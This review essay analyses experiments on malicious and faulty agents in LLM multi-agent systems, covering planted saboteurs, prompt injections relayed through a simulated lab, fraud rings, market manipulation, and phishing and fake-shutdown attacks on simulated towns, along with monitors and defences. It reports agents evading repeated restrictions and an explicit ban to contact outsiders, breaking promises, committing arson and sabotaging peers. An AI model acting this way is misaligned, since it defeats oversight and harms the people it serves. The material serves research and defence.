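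Ezaki and colleagues also fitted a rule to each of three descriptions. All three rules predicted the model's responses to prepared situations held out from the fitting. But only one rule had training data that adequately covered the situations that arose when agents interacted. A revised version of that rule improved the average predictions for new populations, though not for every outcome. A rule can therefore predict responses to isolated situations and still be unreliable for simulating a society of interacting agents.

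Researchers could test the rule better by pausing a large simulation at random moments, giving the real model the situations that randomly chosen agents face, and comparing its decisions with the rule's. If the model passes on a false answer 80 percent of the time, 400 checks would measure that rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Whether that is precise enough depends on the conclusion. When γ is 0.1, an error of 0.02 in β hardly matters if β is 0.5, but if β is 0.11 it can change whether the simulation produces an outbreak.

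Random checks are much less useful for rare behaviour. If, once in a thousand decisions, the model does something that the rule never does, researchers need about 3,000 checks for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. In a society of 100,000 agents that each make one decision per round, it would happen about a hundred times per round, and a single case might start an outbreak. An attacker would also look for the inputs on which the model departs furthest from the rule. Limiting a rule's error on inputs that an attacker chooses is still an open problem.

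## Experiments with a malicious agent planted in a small team

If the society is small enough, researchers can run the agents on an actual language model instead of using a rule to approximate it. They set up a working team of two to eight agents, make one or more of them malicious, and measure how much worse the team does.

### The standard design

The researcher first has the team complete a set of tasks with every member honest. The researcher then gives one member hidden instructions to sabotage the work, sends it a hostile message, or replaces it with a script, and has the team repeat the tasks. The drop in the team's score measures the harm. To study a defence or a topology, the researcher repeats both runs with only that changed, because the change may also affect honest teams.

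Everything except the factor being tested has to stay the same. In the tests of *SAIGuard* (2026), a defence for LLM teams, every method compared faced three attackers among eight agents, with the same tasks, topology and number of rounds. The wording of the agents' instructions also has to stay the same, which is easier to overlook. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), four agents play a game in which each broadcasts one word and then hunts either stag or hare. A hare hunter always gets 3 points. Stag hunters get 10 each if all four hunt stag, and nothing otherwise. When the instructions said that everyone could see every word, the agents hunted stag 82 percent of the time. When the instructions said that each agent saw only its two neighbours' words, they hunted stag 35 percent of the time. When the same restriction applied but the instructions didn't mention it,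 they hunted stag every time.

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapses because players know messages are hidden, rather than because they lose information. But the instructions that mentioned visibility also gave the number of players and asked whether it was safe to cooperate, given what unseen players might have said. Even when all words were visible, cooperation was 82 percent with these instructions and 100 percent without them, so the wording probably accounts for part of the effect.

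The number of runs matters as much as the controls. If the team succeeds in a share p₁ of runs in one condition and p₂ in the other, each condition needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A fall from 80 to 60 percent takes about 80 runs per condition, a fall to 70 percent about 290, and a fall to 75 percent about 1,090. Using identical tasks in both conditions can reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty cancel out. But asking whether an attacker harms one topology more than another means comparing two falls, which takes four conditions and roughly twice as many runs in each.

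### The simulated chemistry laboratory

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a laboratory in which seven agents worked on porous crystals. An agent called Atlas managed the project and another, Deng, operated the robot. After the team had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the other five agents, chosen at random. The instruction used a pretext, such as an emergency, to get the laboratory to mix chemicals that would explode. In one run without defences, Faraday passed the instruction to Curie, Curie to Atlas and Atlas to Deng, which ran the code. The agents reworded the message as they passed it on, so a filter that looked for the original text would have missed the later versions.

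The researchers tested four defences. Two were instructions added to every agent's prompt. One told the agent to beware of suspicious messages, and the other also told it to work actively against their spread. The other two defences were "vaccines", false memories of an unrelated malicious request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscope to some address. In the passive vaccine the agent remembers refusing, and in the active one it also remembers warning its colleagues.

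In a second experiment, the researchers measured the defences' side effects by giving harmless but odd requests to 30 agents, each with a history of seven messages.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

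The instructions raised robustness by about 11 points but lowered cooperation by 26 to 35 points. With one version of GPT-4o, the active instruction cut acceptance from 92 to 17 percent. The vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation, so whether added security reduces cooperation depends on the defence.

There were enough runs to support only part of the ranking. Each defence had 180 runs, 36 with each of five models. The active vaccine's lead of 13.3 points over no defence is convincing, with a standard error of 3.9. The passive vaccine is 6.7 points above no defence and 6.7 below the active vaccine, with standard errors of 4.2 and 3.6, so either gap could be chance. Separating the two vaccines reliably would take about 400 runs each. The active vaccine and the two instructions are within 3 points of each other, too close to rank.

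The average also combines very different results for different models. With the active vaccine, GPT-4o mini rose from 18 safe runs out of 36 to 31, which accounts for more than half of the total gain, while GPT-3.5 fell from 31 to 29. The researchers used only 12 malicious prompts, running each three times per model and defence. Using the same prompts for every defence makes the comparison fair, but the standard errors understate the uncertainty about how the defences would perform on new prompts.

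"Robust" here means only that there was no explosion. A run also ended when the agents stopped messaging each other, so a laboratory that had stopped working would count as robust. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is an imperfect proxy for working well together. All five models are OpenAI versions from 2024, so the percentages are out of date. The design is still useful because it separately measures how much each defence reduces cooperation.

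### Faulty members in different kinds of team

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares six existing team frameworks, two for each of three structures. In linear teams each agent hands its work to the next, in flat teams the agents talk as equals, and in hierarchical teams a higher-level agent directs or judges the others.

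The researchers corrupted one agent in one of two ways. The first was to rewrite the agent's instructions so that it would make mistakes the other agents were unlikely to notice. The second was to leave the agent honest but alter its messages, adding errors to a fifth of the lines by default. The teams ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

Scores out of 100 fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchical teams, 12.1 and 9.2 percent for the two methods, so the ranking of the team structures is more reliable than the exact figures. Among tasks, the drop was largest for writing code, at 22.6 points, followed by mathematics at 9.9, judging texts at 5.4 and translation at 4.7.

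The hierarchical teams may have held up better for reasons other than hierarchy. In the linear teams, the faulty agent wrote the code that later agents had to work with. In one of the hierarchical frameworks, it was one of two debaters, and a judge heard both. Having a spare member could explain the result just as well as hierarchy does. Both hierarchical frameworks also ran all four tasks, while one linear and one flat framework ran only the coding task, where faults did the most damage.

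Some injected errors improved the team's work. In one case, an error prompted another agent to ask for a correction, and the new version also fixed an older, unnoticed mistake. A debating team running on GPT-3.5 improved by up to 12.1 percent at judging texts. Clumsy sabotage can therefore make a team look more robust than it is. Subtler deception worked better, such as a code comment claiming that someone had already fixed the bug, which misled all six frameworks.

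Checking agents' work was an effective defence against these faults. In a linear coding team, the rewritten agent reduced accuracy from 76.2 to 43.3 percent. Adding both an agent that inspected every message and instructions to challenge colleagues' work brought accuracy back to 75.0 percent.

### No topology is safest for every task

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, planted a saboteur that stayed polite and in character. It used one of four strategies: arguing for a second-best solution, shifting the discussion to a different question, inventing facts or wasting time. The team worked under a central coordinator, as equal peers who voted, or in layers with a checker at the bottom. All agents ran on GPT-4o mini and answered 100 questions for each combination of task, structure and strategy.

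Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, studied a different threat, in which all the agents were honest and a malicious user asked the team to do something harmful. The table shows the harm in Xie's, Hagag's and Huang's studies. For Xie's, it gives the drop under the most damaging strategy, and for Hagag's, the share of harmful tasks that teams running on GPT-4o completed.

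| Study | Task | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Average of four tasks | Hierarchical, −5.5 points | Linear, −23.7 points |
| Xie and colleagues | Writing code | Layered, −14 points | Peers, −33 points |
| Xie and colleagues | School mathematics | Coordinator, −11 points | Peers, −29 points |
| Xie and colleagues | Hard multiple choice | Peers, −12 points | Layered, −16 points |
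| Hagag and colleagues | Using a browser | Mesh, 7% | Star, 31% |
| Hagag and colleagues | Writing code | Star, 17.5% | Chain, 42.5% |

With 100 questions per cell, the gap between 12 and 16 points in the multiple-choice row could easily be due to chance. The larger gaps are more credible, and they don't favour one structure. In mathematics, the accuracy of layered teams fell from 94 to 69 percent when the saboteur shifted the question, although Xie and colleagues describe these teams as holding up well in that subject.

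Accuracy also doesn't measure the harm of wasted work. The time-waster hardly changed the number of correct answers, but in teams of peers it increased the text processed per multiple-choice question by 68 percent, which adds to the cost of running the team. Stalling also caused most of the failures in Berdoz and colleagues' experiments.

The studies agree more about which position lets an attacker do the most damage. In the experiments with stubborn agents, it was the centre of a star. In *ACIArena* (2026), which tested debating teams on mathematics, corrupting the member that combined the others' answers usually did the most harm. El Mir's team replaced one hunter with a script that always announced "stag" and hunted hare. The honest agents hunted stag 13 percent of the time when the script was at the centre of a star and 28 percent when it was at the edge. In a star with no attacker, the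 rate was only 24 percent when the agents knew about the restriction, so the script did no visible harm at the edge. Huang's team also found more damage from corrupting the agents that hand out work, but the differences were under 5 points on 164 problems, about one standard error.

The browser results look like an exception because the attacker was the client. In the star, a coordinator split the request into single steps, such as a click, so the specialists could not see its overall purpose. In the mesh, each agent saw the whole request and could refuse it. Limiting what members see can limit the harm a lying member does, but it can also hide a harmful purpose from the honest members. Researchers who test against only one of these threats may therefore recommend a structure that is weak against the other.

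Newer models change the size of these effects. With GPT-5.4, Hagag's teams completed at most 3 percent of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks in any arrangement. In *TopoDIM* (2026), a coding team on the open model GPT-OSS-120B lost between 0.3 and 1.2 points when one member was instructed to fail, depending on how the team arranged its communication, far less than the 22.6 points lost in Huang's coding tests. The newer team may have been better at catching errors, or its saboteur may have been worse at making them. Confirming the 0.9-point difference between communication arrangements would take tens of thousands of runs per condition unless the tasks were matched.

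### Spotting a rogue agent

In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) tried to stop a rogue agent before it ruined the team's task. They used a detective game in which one agent knows what the culprit looks like and another has descriptions of the suspects. A wrong accusation ends the game. A monitor estimated an agent's uncertainty from the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to alternative words, such as the suspects' names. If the monitor predicted failure, the game restarted.

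With up to two restarts, the success rate rose by 6.1 points with GPT-4o, 10.6 with Llama 3.1 and 10.3 with Qwen 2.5. With Qwen, the least accurate monitor raised the success rate by only about 2 points, so restarts alone don't explain the improvement. In a simulated fishery where agents had to avoid overfishing, the fish survived in 11 of 20 games, up from 7 of 20, but that is too few games to rule out chance.

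In Barbi and colleagues' study, a "rogue" agent is a confused one. Of the 50 alarms they examined, 48 percent followed a false statement that the agent had made up, and 28 percent followed repeated questions, a forgotten role or forgotten information. They found no problem in the remaining 24 percent. This monitor might miss a planted liar, which knows what it is trying to do and so has no reason to be uncertain. Researchers would need to repeat the study with deliberate saboteurs before treating it as evidence about malicious agents.

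Xie's team tested detection on deliberate saboteurs. Their system scores each agent on personality traits such as honesty, based on its early messages. It then questions the agent as the work goes on and flags it if its scores change too much. They report high accuracy on transcripts of multiple-choice tasks. Because the system looks for change, it should have more trouble with an agent that lies consistently from its first message.

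### One defector in a shared fishery

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) used the same fishery to study selfish behaviour. Four agents talked and then decided how much to catch, and the remaining fish doubled each round up to a maximum. One of the four agents followed a strategy such as greed, deception, threats or panic buying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five plans for this agent, rejected those that broke the rules, chose the best and revised that plan after every round.

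Honest groups running on GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-5 mini kept the fishery going for the full 12 rounds in every run. With a defector, the fishery never lasted that long under GPT-4.1 mini and collapsed after 5.2 rounds on average, compared with 6.0 under GPT-5 mini. The paper's summary emphasises the perfect record of honest groups, but that record holds only for these two models. Honest groups running on Llama 3.3 lasted all 12 rounds in only 20 percent of runs. Groups running on Mistral 7B failed after one round with or without a defector, so their results can't show how much harm a defector does.

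Much of the collapse follows from arithmetic. Suppose there are 100 fish, the three honest agents catch 10 each and the defector catches 25, for a total of 55 per round. The first round leaves 45 fish, which double to 90. The stock recovers to only 70 after the second round and 30 after the third, so the fishery collapses in round four. A script that always caught 25 fish would have the same effect. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether honest agents reduce their own catch or find a way to restrain the defector.

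The defector's preparation made a large difference. In the fishery with GPT-4.1 mini, a defector with a single unchecked plan reduced the group to 51 percent of its normal score on a combined measure of survival, catch and fairness, while one prepared with the full procedure reduced it to 16 percent. The honest agents were the same in both cases, so the scores depend on the defector as well as the team.

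### Villains that refuse, overact or forget

In most of these experiments, the malicious agent is a language model instructed to misbehave. Because developers train such models to be helpful and honest, the model may refuse the role or play it poorly. The greedy agent in the fishery was told to be openly selfish, and one of its planned messages was "I don't care about tomorrow." Human readers recognised the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 conversations across the six strategies. Kulshreshtha and colleagues present this as evidence of realism, but an attacker that readers recognise so easily may also be easy for teammates to spot.

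*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well leading models of the time could play 800 fictional characters. Another model deducted points for lines that didn't fit the character, and a flawless performance scored at least 5. The average was 3.21 for moral paragons and 2.62 for villains. Deceitful and selfish characters were among the hardest to play. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, wrote a scene between two scheming rulers as a shouting match. Letting the models reason first didn't help, and those that ranked highest for general conversation were often mediocre at playing villains. A planted agent that replaced deceit with open hostility would be much easier to detect, though acting in a story is not the same as sabotaging a team.

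Huang's team found that faulty agents running on GPT-3.5 gradually stopped making errors as colleagues asked for corrections, and sometimes made none because their instructions also told them to be stealthy. When the teams moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the harm from rewritten agents rose from 11.4 to 18.2 points. The harm from altered messages, where GPT-3.5 wrote the errors in both cases, stayed almost the same, at 12.1 and 11.3 points. This suggests that the harm from rewritten agents rose because the faulty agents had become more competent, not because the teams had become more fragile.

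Such changes can make comparisons between models misleading. Suppose the malicious agent refuses its orders in 40 percent of runs and ruins half of the others. The team then fails in 30 percent of all runs. If a new model refuses in 80 percent of runs, failures drop to 10 percent, even if the honest agents are no better at resisting sabotage. Researchers can separate the two effects by also testing mixed teams, in which one model plays the malicious agent and the other plays the honest agents, and then swapping the roles. They should also report how often the malicious agent carried out its orders.

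Small changes in wording may affect how a model plays its role. Barbi's agents, all meant to be honest, often struggled when the game used the words "accuse", "suspect" and "culprit". The researchers suspected that safety training had caused the difficulty, and they changed the accusation to an award and the culprit to a winner.

### Attackers of known skill

A scripted traitor can't refuse its role or forget it. In El Mir's game, readers know exactly what the traitor does in each round. But it keeps announcing "stag" even after it has betrayed everyone four times. A capable attacker might apologise, blame someone else or cooperate for a while. The version that hunted hare at random half the time was only slightly less predictable. It earned 2.64 points per round to the honest agents' 2.37, a difference well within the margin of error. Injected errors have a known frequency, but their quality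 depends on the model that writes them. A prompted model can adapt to the other agents, but nobody knows how good it is at sabotage.

Researchers could measure a malicious agent's skill before planting it in a team. They could count how many of its errors get past a standard reviewer, how far its arguments move a standard group of honest agents, and how often it completes a harmful assignment without refusing or revealing it. They could then plant attackers of different skill levels in the same team and report the harm at each level. The results would show whether a defence works against weak attackers but fails against strong ones, and laboratories could compare results without using the same attacker.

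It is unclear whether one scale could cover different kinds of sabotage, since an agent that hides bugs well may be a poor liar in a negotiation. Researchers would also have to recalibrate the scale as reviewers improve, because an attack that fools one model may fail against the next. Setting the top of the scale is harder because, as with persuasive messages, the strongest attacker built so far gives only a lower bound on what is possible.

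## Experiments on large and long-running agent populations

Agents in large groups that keep running develop shared habits, trade with strangers and form coalitions, and a malicious participant can exploit all of these. In a small team that disbands after one task, a malicious agent has little time to win allies, and whatever it leaves in another agent's memory soon stops mattering. Experiments on large, long-running groups cost far more than tests on small teams, so researchers often run each version only once.

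### A minority that overturns a convention

In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published an experiment on how LLM agents form conventions and how a minority of agents can replace those conventions. They used populations of 24 to 200 agents, each running on one of four models (three versions of Llama, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). In every round, two randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its last few meetings and didn't know it belonged to a larger population.

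The populations nevertheless settled on a single letter. Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. The researchers then added committed agents that always used a different letter. Once these agents made up a large enough share of the population, the other agents switched to their letter. The share needed ranged from a few percent to about two thirds, depending on the model and which letter the population had settled on.

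A simple rule explains why there is a threshold at all. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever letter most of its last five partners used. If a share x of all choices are the new letter, the probability that an ordinary agent uses it is

g(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵.

If committed agents make up a share c of the population, x settles where x = c + (1 − c)g(x). When c is 10 percent, about 1 percent of ordinary agents are using the new letter at any time, and when c is 16 percent, about 8 percent are. Above roughly 16.5 percent, the only solution is x = 1, and the whole population switches. In a large population, a minority below the threshold converts few ordinary agents however long it persists, whereas in the averaging models of opinion a single stubborn agent eventually brings everyone to its view.

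Thresholds make it risky to extrapolate from a small attack. A tester who planted 10 percent committed agents and saw almost no effect would be badly wrong to expect only twice that effect from 20 percent. The experiment also used letters, and an agent's only reason to prefer one letter is that others use it. A rule against revealing an owner's budget has a purpose that agents can understand, so they might defend it more firmly than a letter.

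### Fraud rings on a social platform

Unlike the committed agents, which only repeated themselves, the malicious agents that Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied in *When AI Agents Collude Online* could plan together. The researchers simulated a social platform where 100 honest agents and 10 fraudsters could post, comment and send private messages. The fraudsters shared the goal of persuading as many honest agents as possible to transfer money, but each decided for itself whether to cooperate with the others. The honest agents ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, and the researchers varied the fraudsters' model.

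The experiment measured the share of private conversations that ended in a successful fraud and the share of honest agents defrauded by the end. When the fraudsters ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64 percent of conversations ended in fraud and 17 percent of honest agents lost money. With DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 60 percent and 41 percent. DeepSeek-R1's fraudsters wrote 1,548 public comments, compared with 193 by GPT-4o's, and each new comment helped keep a fraudulent post near the top of other agents' feeds. Activity alone wasn't enough, since fraudsters running on Qwen-2.5-72B posted even more often than DeepSeek-R1's but defrauded only 2 percent of honest agents.

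The researchers measured the effect of collusion by repeating the DeepSeek-R1 experiment without the fraudsters' private channel for sharing information and planning. The share of honest agents defrauded fell from 41 to 17 percent. Both versions had ten fraudsters, so the 24-point difference is an estimate of how much harm coordination added.

Smaller differences in the study are less reliable. The same basic setting, with DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudsters' model, produced different results across comparisons, with 11, 12 and 15 percent of honest agents defrauded. The fall from 10 to 8 percent after the platform attached warnings to Claude's fraudulent posts is therefore little evidence that the warnings worked. With DeepSeek-V3, the warnings cut the share defrauded from 15 to 10 percent, while the success rate of private conversations rose from 45.8 to 50 percent. Ren and colleagues interpret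 this rise as a sign that the fraudsters adapted. But 45.8 percent is what 11 successes in 24 conversations would give, and in a sample that small, one more success raises the rate by about 4 points.

The researchers also kept the number of fraudsters at ten while adding honest agents. The last column below is the share defrauded multiplied by the number of honest agents.

| Honest agents | Share defrauded | Number of victims |
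|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 12 |
| 200 | 7.5% | 15 |
| 500 | 1.4% | 7 |

The share falls throughout, although the fraudsters found slightly more victims among 200 agents than among 100. Ten fraudsters can only hold so many conversations, but an attacker who can create more accounts doesn't face that limit. When the researchers scaled up both groups to 100 fraudsters and 1,000 honest agents, the fraud started more slowly. After 50 steps, 7.4 percent of honest agents had lost money, compared with 13 percent in the small population. After 100 steps, the figures were 16.5 and 18 percent. Stopping the test halfway would have made the larger society look much safer. Both figures were still rising when the runs ended, so they don't show where the harm would have levelled off.

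Conversation length mattered even more. DeepSeek-R1's fraudsters had succeeded in 10.8 percent of private conversations after five rounds of dialogue and in 60.2 percent after 40 rounds, so a five-round test would have found less than a fifth of the fraud.

Two defences worked well against DeepSeek-V3's fraudsters. In the first, a monitoring model read all public activity and removed suspicious accounts. It caught about three quarters of the fraudsters, removed no honest agents, and reduced the share of agents defrauded from 15 to 3 percent. In the second, honest agents warned each other about attempted fraud. This reduced the share to 2 percent when all of them took part, and worked nearly as well when half did. An adaptive attacker could weaken the monitor by keeping its public posts bland and committing the fraud in private messages. Fraudsters might also abuse the warnings by falsely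 accusing honest agents.

### Manipulation in a market

In a market, a malicious seller competes with honest ones for customers who are already looking to buy. Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, released in 2025, to study such markets. Its main experiments had 300 business agents and 100 customer agents looking for restaurants or home-improvement contractors. Each customer agent searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one.

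The researchers had some businesses use manipulative tactics and compared the payments they received with those in a control condition. The milder tactics included invented credentials, false claims of popularity and warnings about competitors. The strongest were prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every tactic, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all but the strongest injections. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, sent all payments to the manipulative business when it used prompt injection. The two smaller models also paid more to businesses that used invented credentials or false claims of popularity.

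Customers' agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, whichever model they used. This made speed 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as quality, so a fast but poor seller could win many sales even with honest messages. Without the control condition, researchers might have attributed those sales to the manipulation.

Each customer's search ended with a purchase, and neither customers nor sellers learned from earlier dealings. The experiment therefore shows how a market responds to manipulation when buyers and sellers have no history with each other. Over several weeks, customers might learn to avoid a dishonest seller, but the seller might also learn which customers' agents are easiest to deceive.

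### Hidden identities in a simulated city

In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) let both sides learn. In a simplified New York, 150 "Blue" agents tried to reach their destinations while avoiding places with billboards. Another 100 "Red" agents tried to talk them into visiting those places, which earned advertising revenue. Agents couldn't see which side others were on, so a Blue agent asking for directions had to decide whom to believe. All agents started with the small model Qwen3-4B. After each simulation, the researchers labelled examples of desirable and undesirable behaviour, trained the agents on them and ran the simulation again, for ten generations.

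The share of Blue agents that reached their destination rose from 46 percent before training to 57.3 percent in the tenth generation. The share that visited a billboard was lowest in the eighth generation, at 70.7 percent. Sinha and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between resisting manipulation and completing the journey. The evidence for this is modest. The success rates correspond to 69 and 86 agents out of 150, so the gain has a standard error of nearly 6 points even if all the agents are independent. Choosing the best of ten generations also favours those that did well by chance. And because the Red agents were training too, Blue may have done better in some generations because Red was weaker. Testing every generation of Blue agents against the same Red agents would separate changes in Blue from changes in Red.

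In every generation, Blue agents given bad advice refused to go straight to the suggested billboard more than 90 percent of the time, yet most of them ended up at one. Sinha and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures to delayed or indirect influence. Repetition could produce the same pattern, as it does when an attacker retries a prompt injection. An agent that refuses bad advice 90 percent of the time has a 72 percent chance of following it at least once in twelve attempts. Such agents would almost always refuse in tests of single conversations, but most would fail during a long journey.

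The 70.7 percent also includes every visit to a billboard, whether or not a Red agent had suggested it. Some Blue agents would probably have passed a billboard without any Red agents in the city, and finding out how many would require a run without Red agents. Reading the transcripts is a poor substitute, because an ordinary detour can look like a manipulated one. When three language models rated how well agents had resisted manipulation, their agreement was only 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 for how directly agents had headed for their destinations.

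### Eight towns and three attacks

Unlike the city, the simulated towns built by Emergence AI, a company that sells agent systems to businesses, had lasting institutions that an attacker could corrupt. *Emergence World* (2026), the paper describing the company's platform, argues that researchers should study not only whether one agent withstands an attack but also whether a compromise spreads and how the population detects it and recovers.

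Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes the experiment whose results the company released that September. Eight towns started in the same state on 29 June, each with ten agents, a town hall, a bank, a library and a police station. The agents had more than 120 tools and earned a currency that they needed to buy energy. An agent that stayed at zero energy for 24 hours was permanently deleted. Seven towns each ran on a single model (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5), and the eighth used a mix of several.

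Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21, according to Inc. Russia. The Grok town ended on the fourth day because all its agents had run out of energy, so only seven towns faced the attacks. The researchers delivered the attacks through channels the agents used every day.

| Attack | Began | What the agents encountered |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Day 4 | Three waves of messages, at first linking to harmful instructions and later containing them |
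| False announcement | Day 10 | A notice in the town hall's name that humans planned to shut the town down |
| Leaked records | Day 13 | A search tool, openly described as the product of a hack, that let anyone read others' private notes |

No town withstood all three attacks. During the phishing attack, agents in all seven towns recognised the threat and warned others, yet some later followed the instructions or saved them. In the Gemini town, one agent used the instructions to raise its own bank balance. Money moved to accounts the attacker had named, and internal data left the town. One resident identified the attack within minutes but later copied the attacker's style to cheat its neighbours. This agent would have passed a test of phishing recognition alone.

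The false announcement exposed a different weakness, since no town checked the news before acting on it. The Gemini town responded after 78 minutes by passing its first constitutional amendment, and later voted to dissolve its bank. In the DeepSeek town, agents investigated and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes. Over the next five days, agents there still treated the shutdown as real in more than 500 queries, 56 of them by the agent that had published the correction. The correction evidently didn't remove the false version from the agents' memories.

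Responses to the leak varied more. Nine agents in the Gemini town made 185 searches, though one agent made 140 of them. An agent in the Qwen town announced that it would not read other residents' notes, then read them six times. In the GPT town, nobody read anyone else's notes, and all eleven searches were about the leak of the tool. Within six minutes, one resident had publicly promised not to look for compromising information. The promise may have helped establish a norm, but with only one town per model, nobody can tell whether the other residents would have behaved the same way without it.

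### Attacks that wait in memory

The towns kept running after each attack so the researchers could watch for later effects. No town removed the traces of the phishing attack. In the Mistral town, three agents saved the harmful code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. An agent that finds such a note weeks later has less reason to be suspicious of it than of the stranger's original message, because the agent wrote the note itself.

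In the Gemini town, about 46 hours after the campaign had ended, an agent took the attackers' link from an old message and tried to open it again. The page was already offline, so the attempt did no harm, but the case doesn't show how much damage it would have done otherwise. The case shows that an attack can resurface after a delay. Techno-Science points out that a check immediately after the attack could have suggested that the problem was over.

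Stored text also complicates the epidemic models of how compromise spreads, because an agent with a harmful note in its memory may behave normally for days and then relapse without any new contact. To measure recovery, researchers would have to inspect memories and message boards as well as behavior.

Emergence AI concludes that safety shouldn't depend on an agent's judgement. It argues that the surrounding system should prevent agents from running outside code, paying unknown accounts or saving a stranger's text in their notes. Qubit notes that the company sells services based on this idea, although the company has also made the data public. The gap between recognising an attack and resisting it supports the claim that agents' judgement isn't enough. But the towns differed only in their models, so the experiment didn't compare towns with and without these safeguards.

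### Coalitions that nobody planned

Agents in the towns also organised themselves without an attacker's help. In every town, one agent coined an expression that the others adopted within days and then used without explanation. For example, agents in the GPT town called a search that had demonstrably found nothing a "clean null". This resembles the naming experiment, except that the new conventions carried meaning. The human observers found the agents' language hard to understand, according to *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026). A monitor that searches for suspicious words would have the same difficulty, even if no agent was trying to hide anything.

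The most persistent coalition formed in the Claude town. While studying their economy, the agents decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation. They divided up the work, set up public channels and received replies from four real people. According to Inc. Russia, they kept pursuing this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. When the researchers closed the remaining route, the agents collectively vowed to stay silent and exchanged about 81 percent fewer messages, although their instructions were to keep working.

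None of this required a malicious participant, but an outside investigator who saw only coordinated rule-breaking followed by sudden silence might well suspect that someone had taken over the town. Agents under an attacker's control could behave similarly, so the pattern alone can't establish the cause.

### The run without an attacker

An earlier experiment by the same company shows how misleading a test without a comparison can be. Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a post about the study, describes five worlds with identical roles, rules and starting conditions but different models. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, which mentions no staged attack, reports that over 15 days agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 111 acts of arson. Those running on Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183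 crimes and were all dead within four days. The world running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no recorded violence.

In the later Gemini town, an agent burned down the bank three days after using the phishing instructions. The timing is weak evidence that the attack caused the fire, because the earlier Gemini agents averaged more than seven acts of arson a day, and at that rate a fire within three days of any event is almost certain. The earlier world isn't a proper comparison, though, because it used an older model and the towns may have differed in other ways. The agent's stated reason is better evidence. It said the fire would create new money through a fault in the system, roughly as the attackers' page had suggested.

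The two experiments also suggest opposite effects of mixing models in one population. In the first, Claude agents that had followed the rules among themselves committed theft and intimidation when they lived with other models. In the second, some agents that had committed dozens or even hundreds of harmful or unwanted acts a day in a town of their own nearly stopped when they lived with other models. Each version of the second experiment ran only once, and its researchers warn that the results can't be used to infer how frequent any effect is. With one run per condition, either experiment's result could be due to chance.

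Results also need careful interpretation when agents attack each other without an outside attacker. In a test by Anthropic in August 2026, Claude agents sabotaged one another. Sabotage alone doesn't show where the intent came from. Sabotage by agents ordered to attack measures their obedience and skill, while sabotage by agents given only conflicting goals is evidence that competition can produce attacks. Repeating the test with compatible goals would show how much of the sabotage the conflict explains. If sabotage still appears, it must have another cause, perhaps a misunderstanding about who owns a shared file.

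For the most informative comparison, researchers would save a running town just before the attack, then continue it several times with the attack and several times without it. All copies would share the same history, friendships and grudges up to that point, but each condition would need more than one copy because they would still diverge by chance. As a rough guide to the computation involved, running the eight towns took more than 850,000 model calls and nearly 50 billion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word), or around 6 billion tokens per town.

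The unattacked copies should receive a harmless message in place of the hostile one. Otherwise the comparison can't separate the effect of hostile content from the effect of any surprising news. For example, a false announcement about a shutdown could be matched with a false announcement about a festival. If both towns rewrote their constitutions within two hours, the cause would be the agents' general haste, and the threat to their existence would matter little.

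### How long a test must run

In the GPT town, ten agents had access to the leaked records for about three days, or 30 agent-days, and none of them read another agent's notes. If intrusions occurred independently at a constant rate r per agent-day, the probability of seeing none would be e^(−30r), which stays above 5 percent for any r below about 0.1. This result is therefore compatible with about one intrusion every ten agent-days, which would mean about 100 intrusions a day in a society of 1,000 agents.

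More agents or more days would lower this limit, and either would work equally well if the rate were constant. The choice matters for attacks that wait in memory, because a thousand agents observed for one day can't reveal an effect that takes two days to appear, whereas ten agents observed for a hundred days might.

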